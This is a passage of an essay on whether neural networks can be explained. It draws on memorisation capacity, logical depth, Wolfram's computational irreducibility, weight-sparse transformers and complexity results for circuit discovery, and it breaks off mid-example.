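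A model's capacity is also different from what it stores. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times what they estimate it could hold. Ball, in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, points out that a model has to compress because the world contains more facts than the model has weights. A model that stored every fact separately would only mirror its training data. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn reusable patterns. Some of the 6,000 books' worth of information must therefore consist of patterns, which a short explanation might cover.

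Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tries to separate the facts a network has learned from its skills. If an institution could plausibly have been founded in any of 500 years, the right year takes about 9 bits to store and can't be derived from other knowledge. Li asked 93 models of known size 1,400 questions of this kind, from easy to very obscure. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although on tests of general ability small recent models match much larger old ones. Li concludes that developers have found ways to pack reasoning and language skills into fewer weights, but not facts.

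The test itself partly creates the link with size, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. The lack of improvement over time is harder to attribute to the test. It supports the argument from content for facts but weakens it for skills, which apparently have shorter descriptions than the ones in older models.

### The recipe for the weights

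A trained network can also be described by its training code, its data and its random seed (a number that fixes every random choice), and this description can be far shorter than the network's weights. Anyone who reran the training from these, with the same arithmetic in the same order, would get the same network. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects.

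But the recipe also includes the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact", and asks whether scientists must include a whole collection of labelled photographs in their description of vision. The recipe for the 8-billion-weight model is much longer than the model itself, because the training text is over 200 times as long as the file of weights.

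*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero learned from only the rules of the game and a training algorithm, with no human games. A few pages of code therefore determine a large network that plays better than any person. By Rao's definition, those pages are a perfect explanation, since they reproduce the network's output for every position. But nobody who reads them learns why the network rates one move above another, so a low Kolmogorov complexity does not make a network easy to understand.

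The recipe leaves out the work of carrying it out. The physicist Charles Bennett measures this work by logical depth, the computing time needed to produce an object from a near-shortest description of it. In Bennett's *Complexity in the Universe*, a string of zeros and a string of coin tosses are both shallow, because a short program can print the zeros quickly and a program that contains the coin tosses can print those just as easily. The second million digits of π may be deep, because the obvious short program has to calculate the first million and discard them. A fossil is deep because it could plausibly have arisen only through a long evolution.

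*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), a later essay by Bennett, gives an exact version. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be, so any quicker account of the object's origin has to include at least s bits of unexplained assumptions. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of an object, and its running time as the length of the object's most plausible history.

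AlphaZero's network seems to be deep in this sense, because its recipe is short but takes a very long series of practice games to carry out. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. A person who wanted to use the recipe to explain a move would have to work through all those games. A useful explanation must be quick to apply as well as short, and whether one exists depends on computational irreducibility rather than on how much the network has learned.

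The explanation may also have to be longer than the recipe. Finzi and colleagues discuss the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The rule fits in a few lines, and an observer with unlimited computing power needs nothing else. An observer with less power benefits from learning about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. Including gliders makes the description longer but easier to reason with. Understanding can therefore require adding to the shortest description, which is hard to reconcile with the view that understanding is simply compression.

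### Rules without the catalogue

No chemist knows all of the more than 200 million substances that have been catalogued, but nobody calls chemistry opaque for this reason. A chemist who knows the elements and the rules of bonding can say roughly how an unfamiliar alcohol will react, and can look up its boiling point. Hayek used the term "explanation of the principle" for knowledge of how a kind of system works without every detail of one instance.

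The same division might be possible in a language model. Li cites earlier findings that the blocks of hidden units work somewhat like lookup tables, in which some weights respond to a subject and others supply information about it. Researchers have located individual facts in these blocks and changed them. If one mechanism retrieves the capital of every country, an account of that mechanism is short, and the capitals are table entries that take up space but need no explanation.

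This reply is less convincing if there are as many rules as facts. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. People have written instruction books for Go for a very long time without explaining how to play it perfectly. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that the useful rules have a heavy tail, so any short list leaves out a great deal.

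How much a short list of rules captures depends on how quickly their usefulness falls off. Suppose each rule is half as useful as the one before. Then the first ten provide 99.9% of the total benefit. Now suppose there are a million rules and the benefit of the kth is proportional to 1/k. Then the first ten provide only 20%, and the first thousand about 52%. The other 999,000 together provide nearly half of the benefit, though each adds almost nothing. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic whom Ball quotes, fears something similar about features. He suggests that most of them may be so rare that researchers could not detect them without a significant breakthrough, and calls them a kind of "dark matter".

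Nobody has measured how useful the successive rules in a language model are, so the less useful ones could together matter a lot or a little. But length is clearly not the only difficulty. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily shrink networks for a standard image-recognition task below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, these take up 400 kilobytes, less than an ordinary book. Yet no one can read such a network and understand it, so its opacity must come from how the numbers work together.

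In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges predicts that the problem will get worse as systems improve. In a perfectly optimised system, he writes, "the map and the territory are the same size", and the only correct explanation of anything the system does is the entire system. Current networks are far from this condition. In tests by Morris and colleagues, doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised its capacity only from about 3.5 bits to 3.8, so most of the bits in the file store nothing. Even for a system with no waste, Gyges's conclusion would not hold for every question. One sentence can explain what a perfectly compressed telephone directory is and how to use it, even though the directory itself can't be shortened.

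### The expert-system argument

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and claims that the abilities that make language models worth having are exactly the ones that nobody can fully explain. The argument relies on expert systems, the dominant kind of AI program in the 1980s. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists, writing down what they knew as if-then rules, and having a computer apply the rules. These programs succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Cheng reasons as follows:

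1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Forty years of experience show that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Some explanations are probably not sets of if-then rules. For example, the network that learned modular addition does it by rotating points on a circle, and this explanation covers all 12,769 sums without listing any. Cheng replies that mathematical formulas are as discrete as language, whereas skill depends on continuous quantities that all affect one another. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*, whose best cut depends at once on the angle of his wrist,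 the wear on his blade and the gap between the bones.

But mathematicians routinely describe mutual dependence of this kind. In the network with two weights, how fast each weight changes depends on the other weight, and a pair of equations describes this exactly. A language model on a computer also isn't continuous, since the computer stores every weight and activation with a limited number of bits.

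Cheng's argument also needs a limit on the length of the rules, because without one a complete set already exists. A unit that computes max(0, z) follows the rule "if the sum is positive, pass it on, and otherwise give 0". A list of such rules for every unit, with the weights filled in and the rest of the arithmetic spelled out, is an expert system that does exactly what the language model does, so expert systems as a class are not weaker. If the rules must be few enough for a person to read, Cheng is probably right that expert systems would be weaker. But then the argument only shows that a short set of rules cannot reproduce everything a model does, which is close to what Rao had already proved. Cheng cites Rao's theorem and claims a stronger conclusion, but gives no argument that supports it.

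The historical evidence is about rules that specialists could state when engineers asked them. English speakers say "big red ball", not "red big ball", and most of them could not tell an interviewer why. Linguists worked out the usual order of adjectives by studying what people say. Researchers who take a trained network apart are in the linguists' position, but they can also change any part of the network and see what happens. The failure of interviews is therefore little evidence of what these researchers will find. It does suggest that a rule book for everything a language model can do would be extremely long, since decades of effort didn't exhaust what specialists knew.

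Even if every premise were true, some valuable abilities could still be explained, because a set of rules that misses something need not miss everything of value. For example, the circuit that continues repeated sequences is useful, works on text the model has never seen, and has a clear explanation. Cheng accepts that interpretability research can expose dangerous blind spots and explain local causes. Cheng also claims that Gödel's theorem stops a model from explaining itself, but that argument is about self-reference, not about what the model has learned.

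### A theory of data

Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. They are answering the objection that, if most of what a network contains comes from its data, the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. They expect data to have such structure because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no single way of learning can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Networks trained in much the same way succeed on text, images and sound, so these must have something in common that the networks exploit.

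Some of it is already known. Zipf's law, which holds for many languages, relates how often a word occurs to its rank in a list of the commonest words:

frequency ∝ 1 / rank

The tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed Zipf's law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 46% of a text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary only 6%. The made-up case of a million rules has the same curve, so heavy tails do occur in the text that language models learn from. We can learn little about language itself from the law, though, because the psychologist George Miller showed in 1957 that a monkey hitting letters and the space bar at random would produce "words" with a similar distribution.

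Natural images follow a power law as well. Any picture is a sum of wavy stripes, some broad and some fine, and the average power of the stripes falls roughly as

power ∝ 1 / f²

where f is the number of stripes that fit across the picture. Stripes half as wide have a quarter of the power. Since simple networks learn strong patterns first, this helps to explain why a network might learn broad shapes before fine details.

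Hierarchy matters more for the argument from content, because it lets a few rules produce an enormous catalogue. Letters form words, words form phrases and phrases form sentences, much as edges form parts of objects and parts form whole objects. A language might have ten symbols at each level and let a writer replace each symbol with either of two pairs of symbols from the level below. Five rounds of replacement turn one symbol into a text of 32. The language needs only 100 rules, two for each of the ten symbols in each of the five rounds. The writer makes 31 choices after picking the first symbol, so there can be 10 × 2³¹, or about 21 billion, different texts. A network that learned the 100 rules would have a short explanation, unlike one that memorised a few billion of the texts, even if both gave the same answers on those texts.

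Real language is much messier than this, and Simon and colleagues list finding a theory that captures natural data as an open problem. They suspect that networks learn from a small set of statistics in the data, but nobody knows which ones, or whether they change during training. If theorists found them, they could explain a network's general abilities using a few measured numbers instead of terabytes of text. Those numbers would not capture particular facts, though. Li argues that accuracy on obscure questions rises steadily with each tenfold increase in model size because the popularity of facts follows a power law too, and each model learns them down to some level of obscurity. With that law, a theorist could estimate what share of museum founding years a model of a given size will get right, but could not work out the years themselves.

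## Could a network's computation have no simpler description?

A network can be opaque even if it has learned very little. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argued that training produces computations nobody can summarise, even in systems small enough to draw on a page. He bases this on computational irreducibility, a property he first studied in much simpler programs.

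### A rule that has to be run

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all change together in steps. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so a rule is a list of eight new values. This is rule 30:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
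|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row, read as a binary number, is 30. There are 256 such lists, and so 256 rules. From a single 1, rule 30 gives:

| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The middle cell goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and there is no known formula for how it continues. The only known way to get its value after a million steps is to do about a million steps' worth of work. Under Rule 254, by contrast, a cell becomes 1 if any of the three cells is 1, so a single 1 grows into a solid block of 2t + 1 ones after t steps. We can therefore calculate that the block will be 2,000,001 cells wide after a million steps without running them.

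A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram expects such processes to be common because of what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that natural systems, people and computers all carry out computations of at most equivalent sophistication, so none of them can systematically predict the others by a shortcut. The principle is not a theorem, and proofs of irreducibility for particular rules are rare. When the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* in 2004, they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, rule 110. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Rule 30 looks at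 least as disorderly, but they knew of no such proof for it.

### What Wolfram's small systems learned

Wolfram trained an ordinary network with about 100 adjustable numbers to reproduce a function with a few jumps. He then simplified the network to see how much of it was needed for learning. It still worked when each unit took input from at most two others, and even when he replaced the numbers with rules.

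His main model, the rule array, is a grid in which each row is computed from the row above, as in a cellular automaton. But each position in the grid can use either of two rules, and these choices take the place of weights. To train the array, a computer changes one choice at random, keeps the change unless the result gets worse, and repeats.

This crude method worked on several tasks. An array that mixed rules 4 and 146 learned to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. Arrays of AND and XOR operations (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1) learned the logical functions of three inputs that give 0 when every input is 0. Another array learned the function with jumps after 50,000 attempted changes. A stripped-down transformer learned to continue a wave.

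Wolfram then drew what happened inside these systems at every step. The pictures nearly always looked random, and different training runs gave different solutions. Few of the solutions followed a procedure he could identify. He concludes that training selects, from the vast range of possible programs, one that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, so that the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there.

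Very simple programs often behave in complicated ways, and Wolfram expects most complicated behaviour to be irreducible. A program that training selects only for its results will therefore probably be irreducible too. People can trace each of its steps, but they can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of why it works.

He also concludes that designers who want to know in advance what a system will do have to keep it reducible, which prevents it from using the full power of computation. He therefore thinks networks restricted to understandable computations would probably not have achieved what ordinary ones have.

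Wolfram holds that every irreducible process still contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that people can predict with little computation. In Rule 30, for example, the pattern always begins 1, 1, 0 on the left from step 2 onwards, because the rule turns those three values into the same three values one place further left. Anyone can therefore state these values after a million steps without running the rule. Wolfram accepts that large networks have pockets too, citing their smooth training curves, but he doubts that we will learn much from these pockets about how a network processes information.

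### Disorder is weak evidence

A process can look complicated without being irreducible, as the network that learned modular addition shows. Wolfram writes only that trained systems use "what we can expect to be" irreducible processes, and he does not prove that the processes in any of his arrays are irreducible.

Some of the disorder seems to come from Wolfram's training method. A single cell of the second rule, put in the right place, can make a pattern last exactly 50 steps, but random changes normally miss this solution. When he instead started from a uniform array, tested every possible change and made the best one each time, he got a solution to this kind of task that he calls "mechanical". Gradient descent is more like this method than like random changes. But the best-change method got stuck on the function with jumps, so it isn't a general way to avoid disorder.

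Wolfram's results also weaken the case for his trade-off. He built arrays by hand for two of the three-input functions, writing each function as a formula in AND and XOR and laying it out on the grid. People can follow these arrays with the help of a diagram. They are considerably larger than the trained arrays but compute exactly the same functions, so in these cases the understandable arrays needed more space but lost no ability.

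### One pass or a long run

Rule 30 is hard to predict because its rule repeats without end. A transformer with 100 layers uses each layer once to produce a token and then stops. Anyone with the weights can find that token by running the network, and a shortcut would save only a modest, fixed amount of work. Wolfram draws the same distinction between his arrays, which use each rule once, and ordinary automata. A long answer is more like rule 30, because the model adds each token to its input before producing the next. Learning how a 10,000-token answer ends may require generating most of it.

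People who complain about opacity usually want a general statement about many inputs. They might want to know that a model will never reveal a certain password, whatever the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can check them all by running the model, and a guarantee requires an argument that covers every case. Irreducibility does not settle whether such an argument exists. Rule 30 has no known shortcut for computing its middle cell, yet a two-line argument proves what its left edge will be at every step.

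It's also unclear that networks get their power from irreducible computation. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes training a 59-layer network on 32 million examples to predict how a cellular automaton would continue. The network got the simple parts right and the complicated parts only roughly. He takes this as typical of machine learning, which does badly when a task requires every step of an irreducible process. If he's right, the tasks that networks do well probably have regularities to exploit. A network might exploit a regularity in a disorderly way, but researchers could still look for the regularity itself.

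### Simple laws for complicated automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton that is unpredictable in detail might be predictable in outline. They used a form of coarse-graining related to the renormalization group. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and gave each block a label, which produces a shorter row of labels. The labels are useful if they follow a rule of their own, so that for every starting row

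labels after N steps = coarse rule applied to the starting labels

Rule 146, one of Wolfram's cellular automata, produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells into blocks of three and label a block 1 only when all its cells are 1, the labels update every three steps according to a simpler rule, rule 128. Under rule 128, a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so a run of 1s loses one from each end at every update. We can therefore predict, without simulating rule 146, that a run of ten blocks labelled 1 will vanish after five updates, or 15 steps of the original automaton.

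But seven of the eight possible blocks get the same label, 0, so the description loses everything narrower than three cells. Swapping one of these seven blocks for another can change the detailed pattern over an ever wider area, but it never changes the labels.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of this general kind for 240 of the 256 rules. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because many of those rules were simple to begin with and some of the descriptions give almost no information. For the provably irreducible rule 110, they labelled a block of five cells 1 if it was 01010 and 0 otherwise. That sequence can appear only in the starting row, so every later label is 0. The prediction is correct for all time, but they admit it is trivial.

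Two years later, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld gave a better example, another automaton that can carry out any computation, with 14 possible values per cell. They found a description with four values that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the rest. However, the automaton's designers had left parts of its rule unspecified, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in.

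The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain were 30, 45, 106, 154 and the rules obtained from these by mirroring, swapping 0 and 1, or both. The behaviour of rule 154 is not especially complicated. The two researchers did not know whether the obstacle was something deep or only a lack of computing power, though they suspected the latter.

*Prediction* (2010) gives a larger-scale example, the air in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet physicists can make approximate predictions about the air as a whole. Irreducible detail therefore does not rule out simple laws, and Wolfram, who compares networks to gases himself, would agree.

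The result about automata is less certain to carry over to networks. Every cell of an automaton follows the same short rule, and Israeli and Goldenfeld think this uniformity is why large blocks tend to behave simply. They limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. A network's weights differ from place to place, like the rules in a rule array. People also can't choose the labels freely, because only certain labellings follow a rule of their own. A language model might therefore have a coarse description that leaves out passwords.

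### Networks built to be readable

If Wolfram's trade-off holds, a network restricted to understandable computations will be weaker. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran an approximate test of this at OpenAI. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

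They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit they could find that still did the task with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

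In another task, the model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The explanation therefore held for inputs that nobody had yet run, which Wolfram thinks people can't generally expect.

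Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model less capable. But when Gao and colleagues made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to read. Extra size therefore eases the trade-off between ability and readability, and much of the remaining drawback is the additional computing.

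The models were small and the tasks easy, and the researchers picked the three circuits they studied closely because they looked simple. They could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described doing so as a challenge. Like Wolfram, Gao and colleagues also concede that more capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

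Later work gives reason for caution about the small circuits. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. He then used the same kind of deletion to look for a circuit for the nonsense task of writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she" correctly. The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the deletions must have created the circuit. Drori replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, which gives smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits. He attributes the problem to the method of deletion and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

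In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested each rule on new text. The rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training clearly helped, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from each model had no short rule that passed. Many of those weights barely affect the output, but even among the most influential weights in the sparse models, only about a quarter had a rule that passed.

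Limiting how many units are active takes less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer to be active at once. A language model wrote a description of each sampled unit and used it to guess which passages would activate that unit. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for units in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for random guessing. In most of the examples tested, about a dozen units were enough to reproduce a prediction.

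Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a sparse model with 8 active units needs hidden layers only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to reach the same loss. But the dense model with the same loss had layers one-eighth as wide. An eightfold increase in width is still a small drawback if sparsity also makes larger models easier to read, which nobody has yet shown.

Some readable structure may already exist in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, it became much more likely to use the other mark. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely with individual neurons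 as with features from sparse autoencoders. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training almost always produces computations with no describable mechanism.

Wolfram's argument is more convincing as a warning than as proof of a limit. Some questions about a network, such as how a very long answer will end, may have no shortcut, but others clearly do, such as how a small model chooses a closing quotation mark. Nobody has a general test to tell them apart, and failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Israeli and Goldenfeld could check every two-label scheme only for blocks of up to four cells, because the number of useful schemes grows from 14 for blocks of two to 65,534 for blocks of four and more than 4 billion for blocks of five. Rule 30 might therefore have a simple description at a larger scale that they did not check.

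## Is the explanation too hard to find even where it exists?

People who look for circuits in a neural network face a problem like that of Israeli and Goldenfeld, who had too many labellings to check. A short explanation may exist even though every method of finding it takes too long, as with a well-encrypted message. Computer scientists have proved many results about how hard such searches are.

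### Rice's theorem

The broadest result is a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. It concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a certain password. Unless the answer to such a question is the same for all programs, no program can answer it correctly for every one.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a checking program could always tell whether a program prints the password. To find out whether a program P stops, someone could give the checker a new program that runs P with its output switched off and then prints the password. The new program prints the password exactly when P stops, so the checker would reveal whether any given P stops. Turing's result rules this out, so the checker cannot exist.

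Rice's theorem does not settle whether neural networks are opaque. Its proof relies on programs that might run forever, but a network stops after its last layer, and a language model stops when it reaches the maximum length its developers set. A fixed network has finitely many possible inputs, because a computer stores each number with a limited number of bits. A simple program can therefore answer any question about the network's outputs by running the network on every input.

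The obstacle is computing time. Suppose a researcher looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces some behaviour by testing every subset of the network's parts. Each part is either in the subset or out of it, so n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. For 40 parts that is about 1.1 trillion subsets, which would take 13 days to test at a million a second. For 100 parts it would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parts in the same time.

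### What makes a question hard

A better method might avoid testing every subset. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time on a problem of size n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. For many puzzles, they know a fast way to check a proposed solution but not a fast way to find one. The hardest puzzles of this kind are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

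Neural networks inherit this difficulty because they can carry out any logical formula, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For inputs of 0 and 1, two kinds of unit are enough:

NOT x = max(0, 1 − x), x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

Someone can turn a logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 only when its input is a solution. If researchers had a fast way to tell whether any network ever outputs 1, they could use it to solve the NP-complete problem of telling whether any such puzzle has a solution.

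Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model that make yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no features: decision diagrams, perceptrons, and neural networks with hidden layers. Decision diagrams are like decision trees, but their branches can rejoin. Perceptrons are networks with no hidden layer, so they only add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Networks with hidden layers |
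|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Do any k of the features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For a coNP-complete question, one counterexample proves the answer is no, but there may be no quick way to confirm a yes. Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are probably harder, because even someone given the right features has no fast way to check them. #P-complete questions involve counting the solutions to a puzzle, which is at least as hard as telling whether there are any.

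The table partly supports the common belief that networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. But even for decision trees, the standard example of a readable model, it is NP-complete to find a small set of features that guarantees a decision, so computational hardness is an imperfect measure of opacity. Barceló and colleagues don't claim it is the right measure. They also found evidence that depth matters. If a further unproven assumption holds and the weights don't have too many digits, the question about reversing a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

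### Searching for circuits

These questions are about a network's inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar ones about its internal units. Is there a circuit of at most k units that gives the network's output by itself? Can someone change the output by removing at most k units, fixing their activations at a set value, or copying in their activations from another run? Is there a small group of units that includes at least one unit from every circuit sufficient for the behaviour?

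All of these are NP-complete or harder, even when the circuit only has to work on one or a few known inputs. If a circuit has to match the network on every possible input, deciding whether a small enough one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In that case the comparison with an encrypted message fails, because even someone given the right circuit would have no fast way to confirm that it was right. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass a set of tests often fail on other inputs.

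Settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, five kinds of method are impossible for the smallest sufficient circuit. Two would find a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of units, or by at most a chosen percentage. The other three would be right in nearly all cases, right with high probability, or always right and usually fast. Many of the questions also stay hard for networks with few layers.

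Some weaker questions are easy, however. Instead of the smallest circuit, a researcher can look for a working circuit with at least one unit known to be essential. The full network reproduces the behaviour and an empty one doesn't, so if the researcher removes the units in a fixed order, the behaviour must break at some point. They can find such a point by removing the first half of the units, then the first quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on. For 100 units this takes at most seven tests, whereas trying every subset would take 4 × 10¹⁶ years. But the circuit may contain many units that contribute nothing.

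A researcher can also easily find units that respond strongly to every example of a concept and to none of a set of other inputs, just by running the inputs and looking at the responses. Checking whether an output stays the same whichever units in a group of ten are removed takes at most 1,024 tests, however large the rest of the network is.

Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely degrades. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding circuits with at least one essential unit. They think this explains why it sometimes gives interesting results and sometimes gives circuits with useless parts.

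### Are trained networks hard cases?

A problem counts as hard if no fast method solves all of its instances, but the instances on which a method fails may be very unusual. Hardness proofs about neural networks often use networks that encode logic puzzles, which nobody would get by training on photographs or text. Engineers routinely check computer chips by turning the design into a large logical formula and using a program to determine whether any input makes it true. This problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, but the programs usually succeed because formulas from real chips have a lot of structure. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate the NP-complete questions they study about circuits in neural networks into satisfiability and use the same programs.

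A program's structure can make an explanation much easier to find. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studied a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with one of four brightness levels, to find how many blocks it needs to keep all its answers the same. Eleven blocks were enough for 510 test inputs, but the program needed 15 for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could prove this without checking every input because the program was a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes and gives one answer for each box. A block is necessary if two boxes with different answers overlap in every other block.

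A neural network's parts are not labelled, so researchers would first have to discover its structure. A good guess about the algorithm can replace most of that search, although nobody can guarantee that someone will make one. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes how neuroscientists had long known which parts of the brain process speech, but understood what each part does much better once they had a hypothesis about the steps involved. Theory also helped Nanda and colleagues recognise the trigonometry in the network that adds modulo 113.

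Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes them easy cases, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or that disagree with one another. This evidence is ambiguous. A method can fail because the problem is hard or because the method is poor, and researchers have worked on automatic circuit discovery for only a few years.

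### Circuits that come with a proof

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how far researchers can get with exact methods. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some region. To test a circuit, they placed it alongside the full network, with both receiving the same input. The verifier tried to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance for any image whose pixels are each within a small distance of their original values. They started with the whole network and removed parts one at a time, each only if the verifier could prove that the smaller circuit still met this condition.

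They compared this with the same procedure using ordinary tests on a few images. Three of the networks process images with filters, which are small sets of weights applied at every position in the image. The search treated each filter as one part.

| Task | Parts searched | Average circuit size, tested / proved | Tested circuits that held throughout the region | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
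| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 units | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The tested circuits took less than a second to find, but most failed for some tiny change to the images they were supposed to explain. The proved circuits held in every case and were only slightly larger, so ordinary tests seem to miss a few parts that matter.

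Removing parts one at a time can still leave a circuit too large. Suppose a network computes x as

x + max(0, x) − max(0, x)

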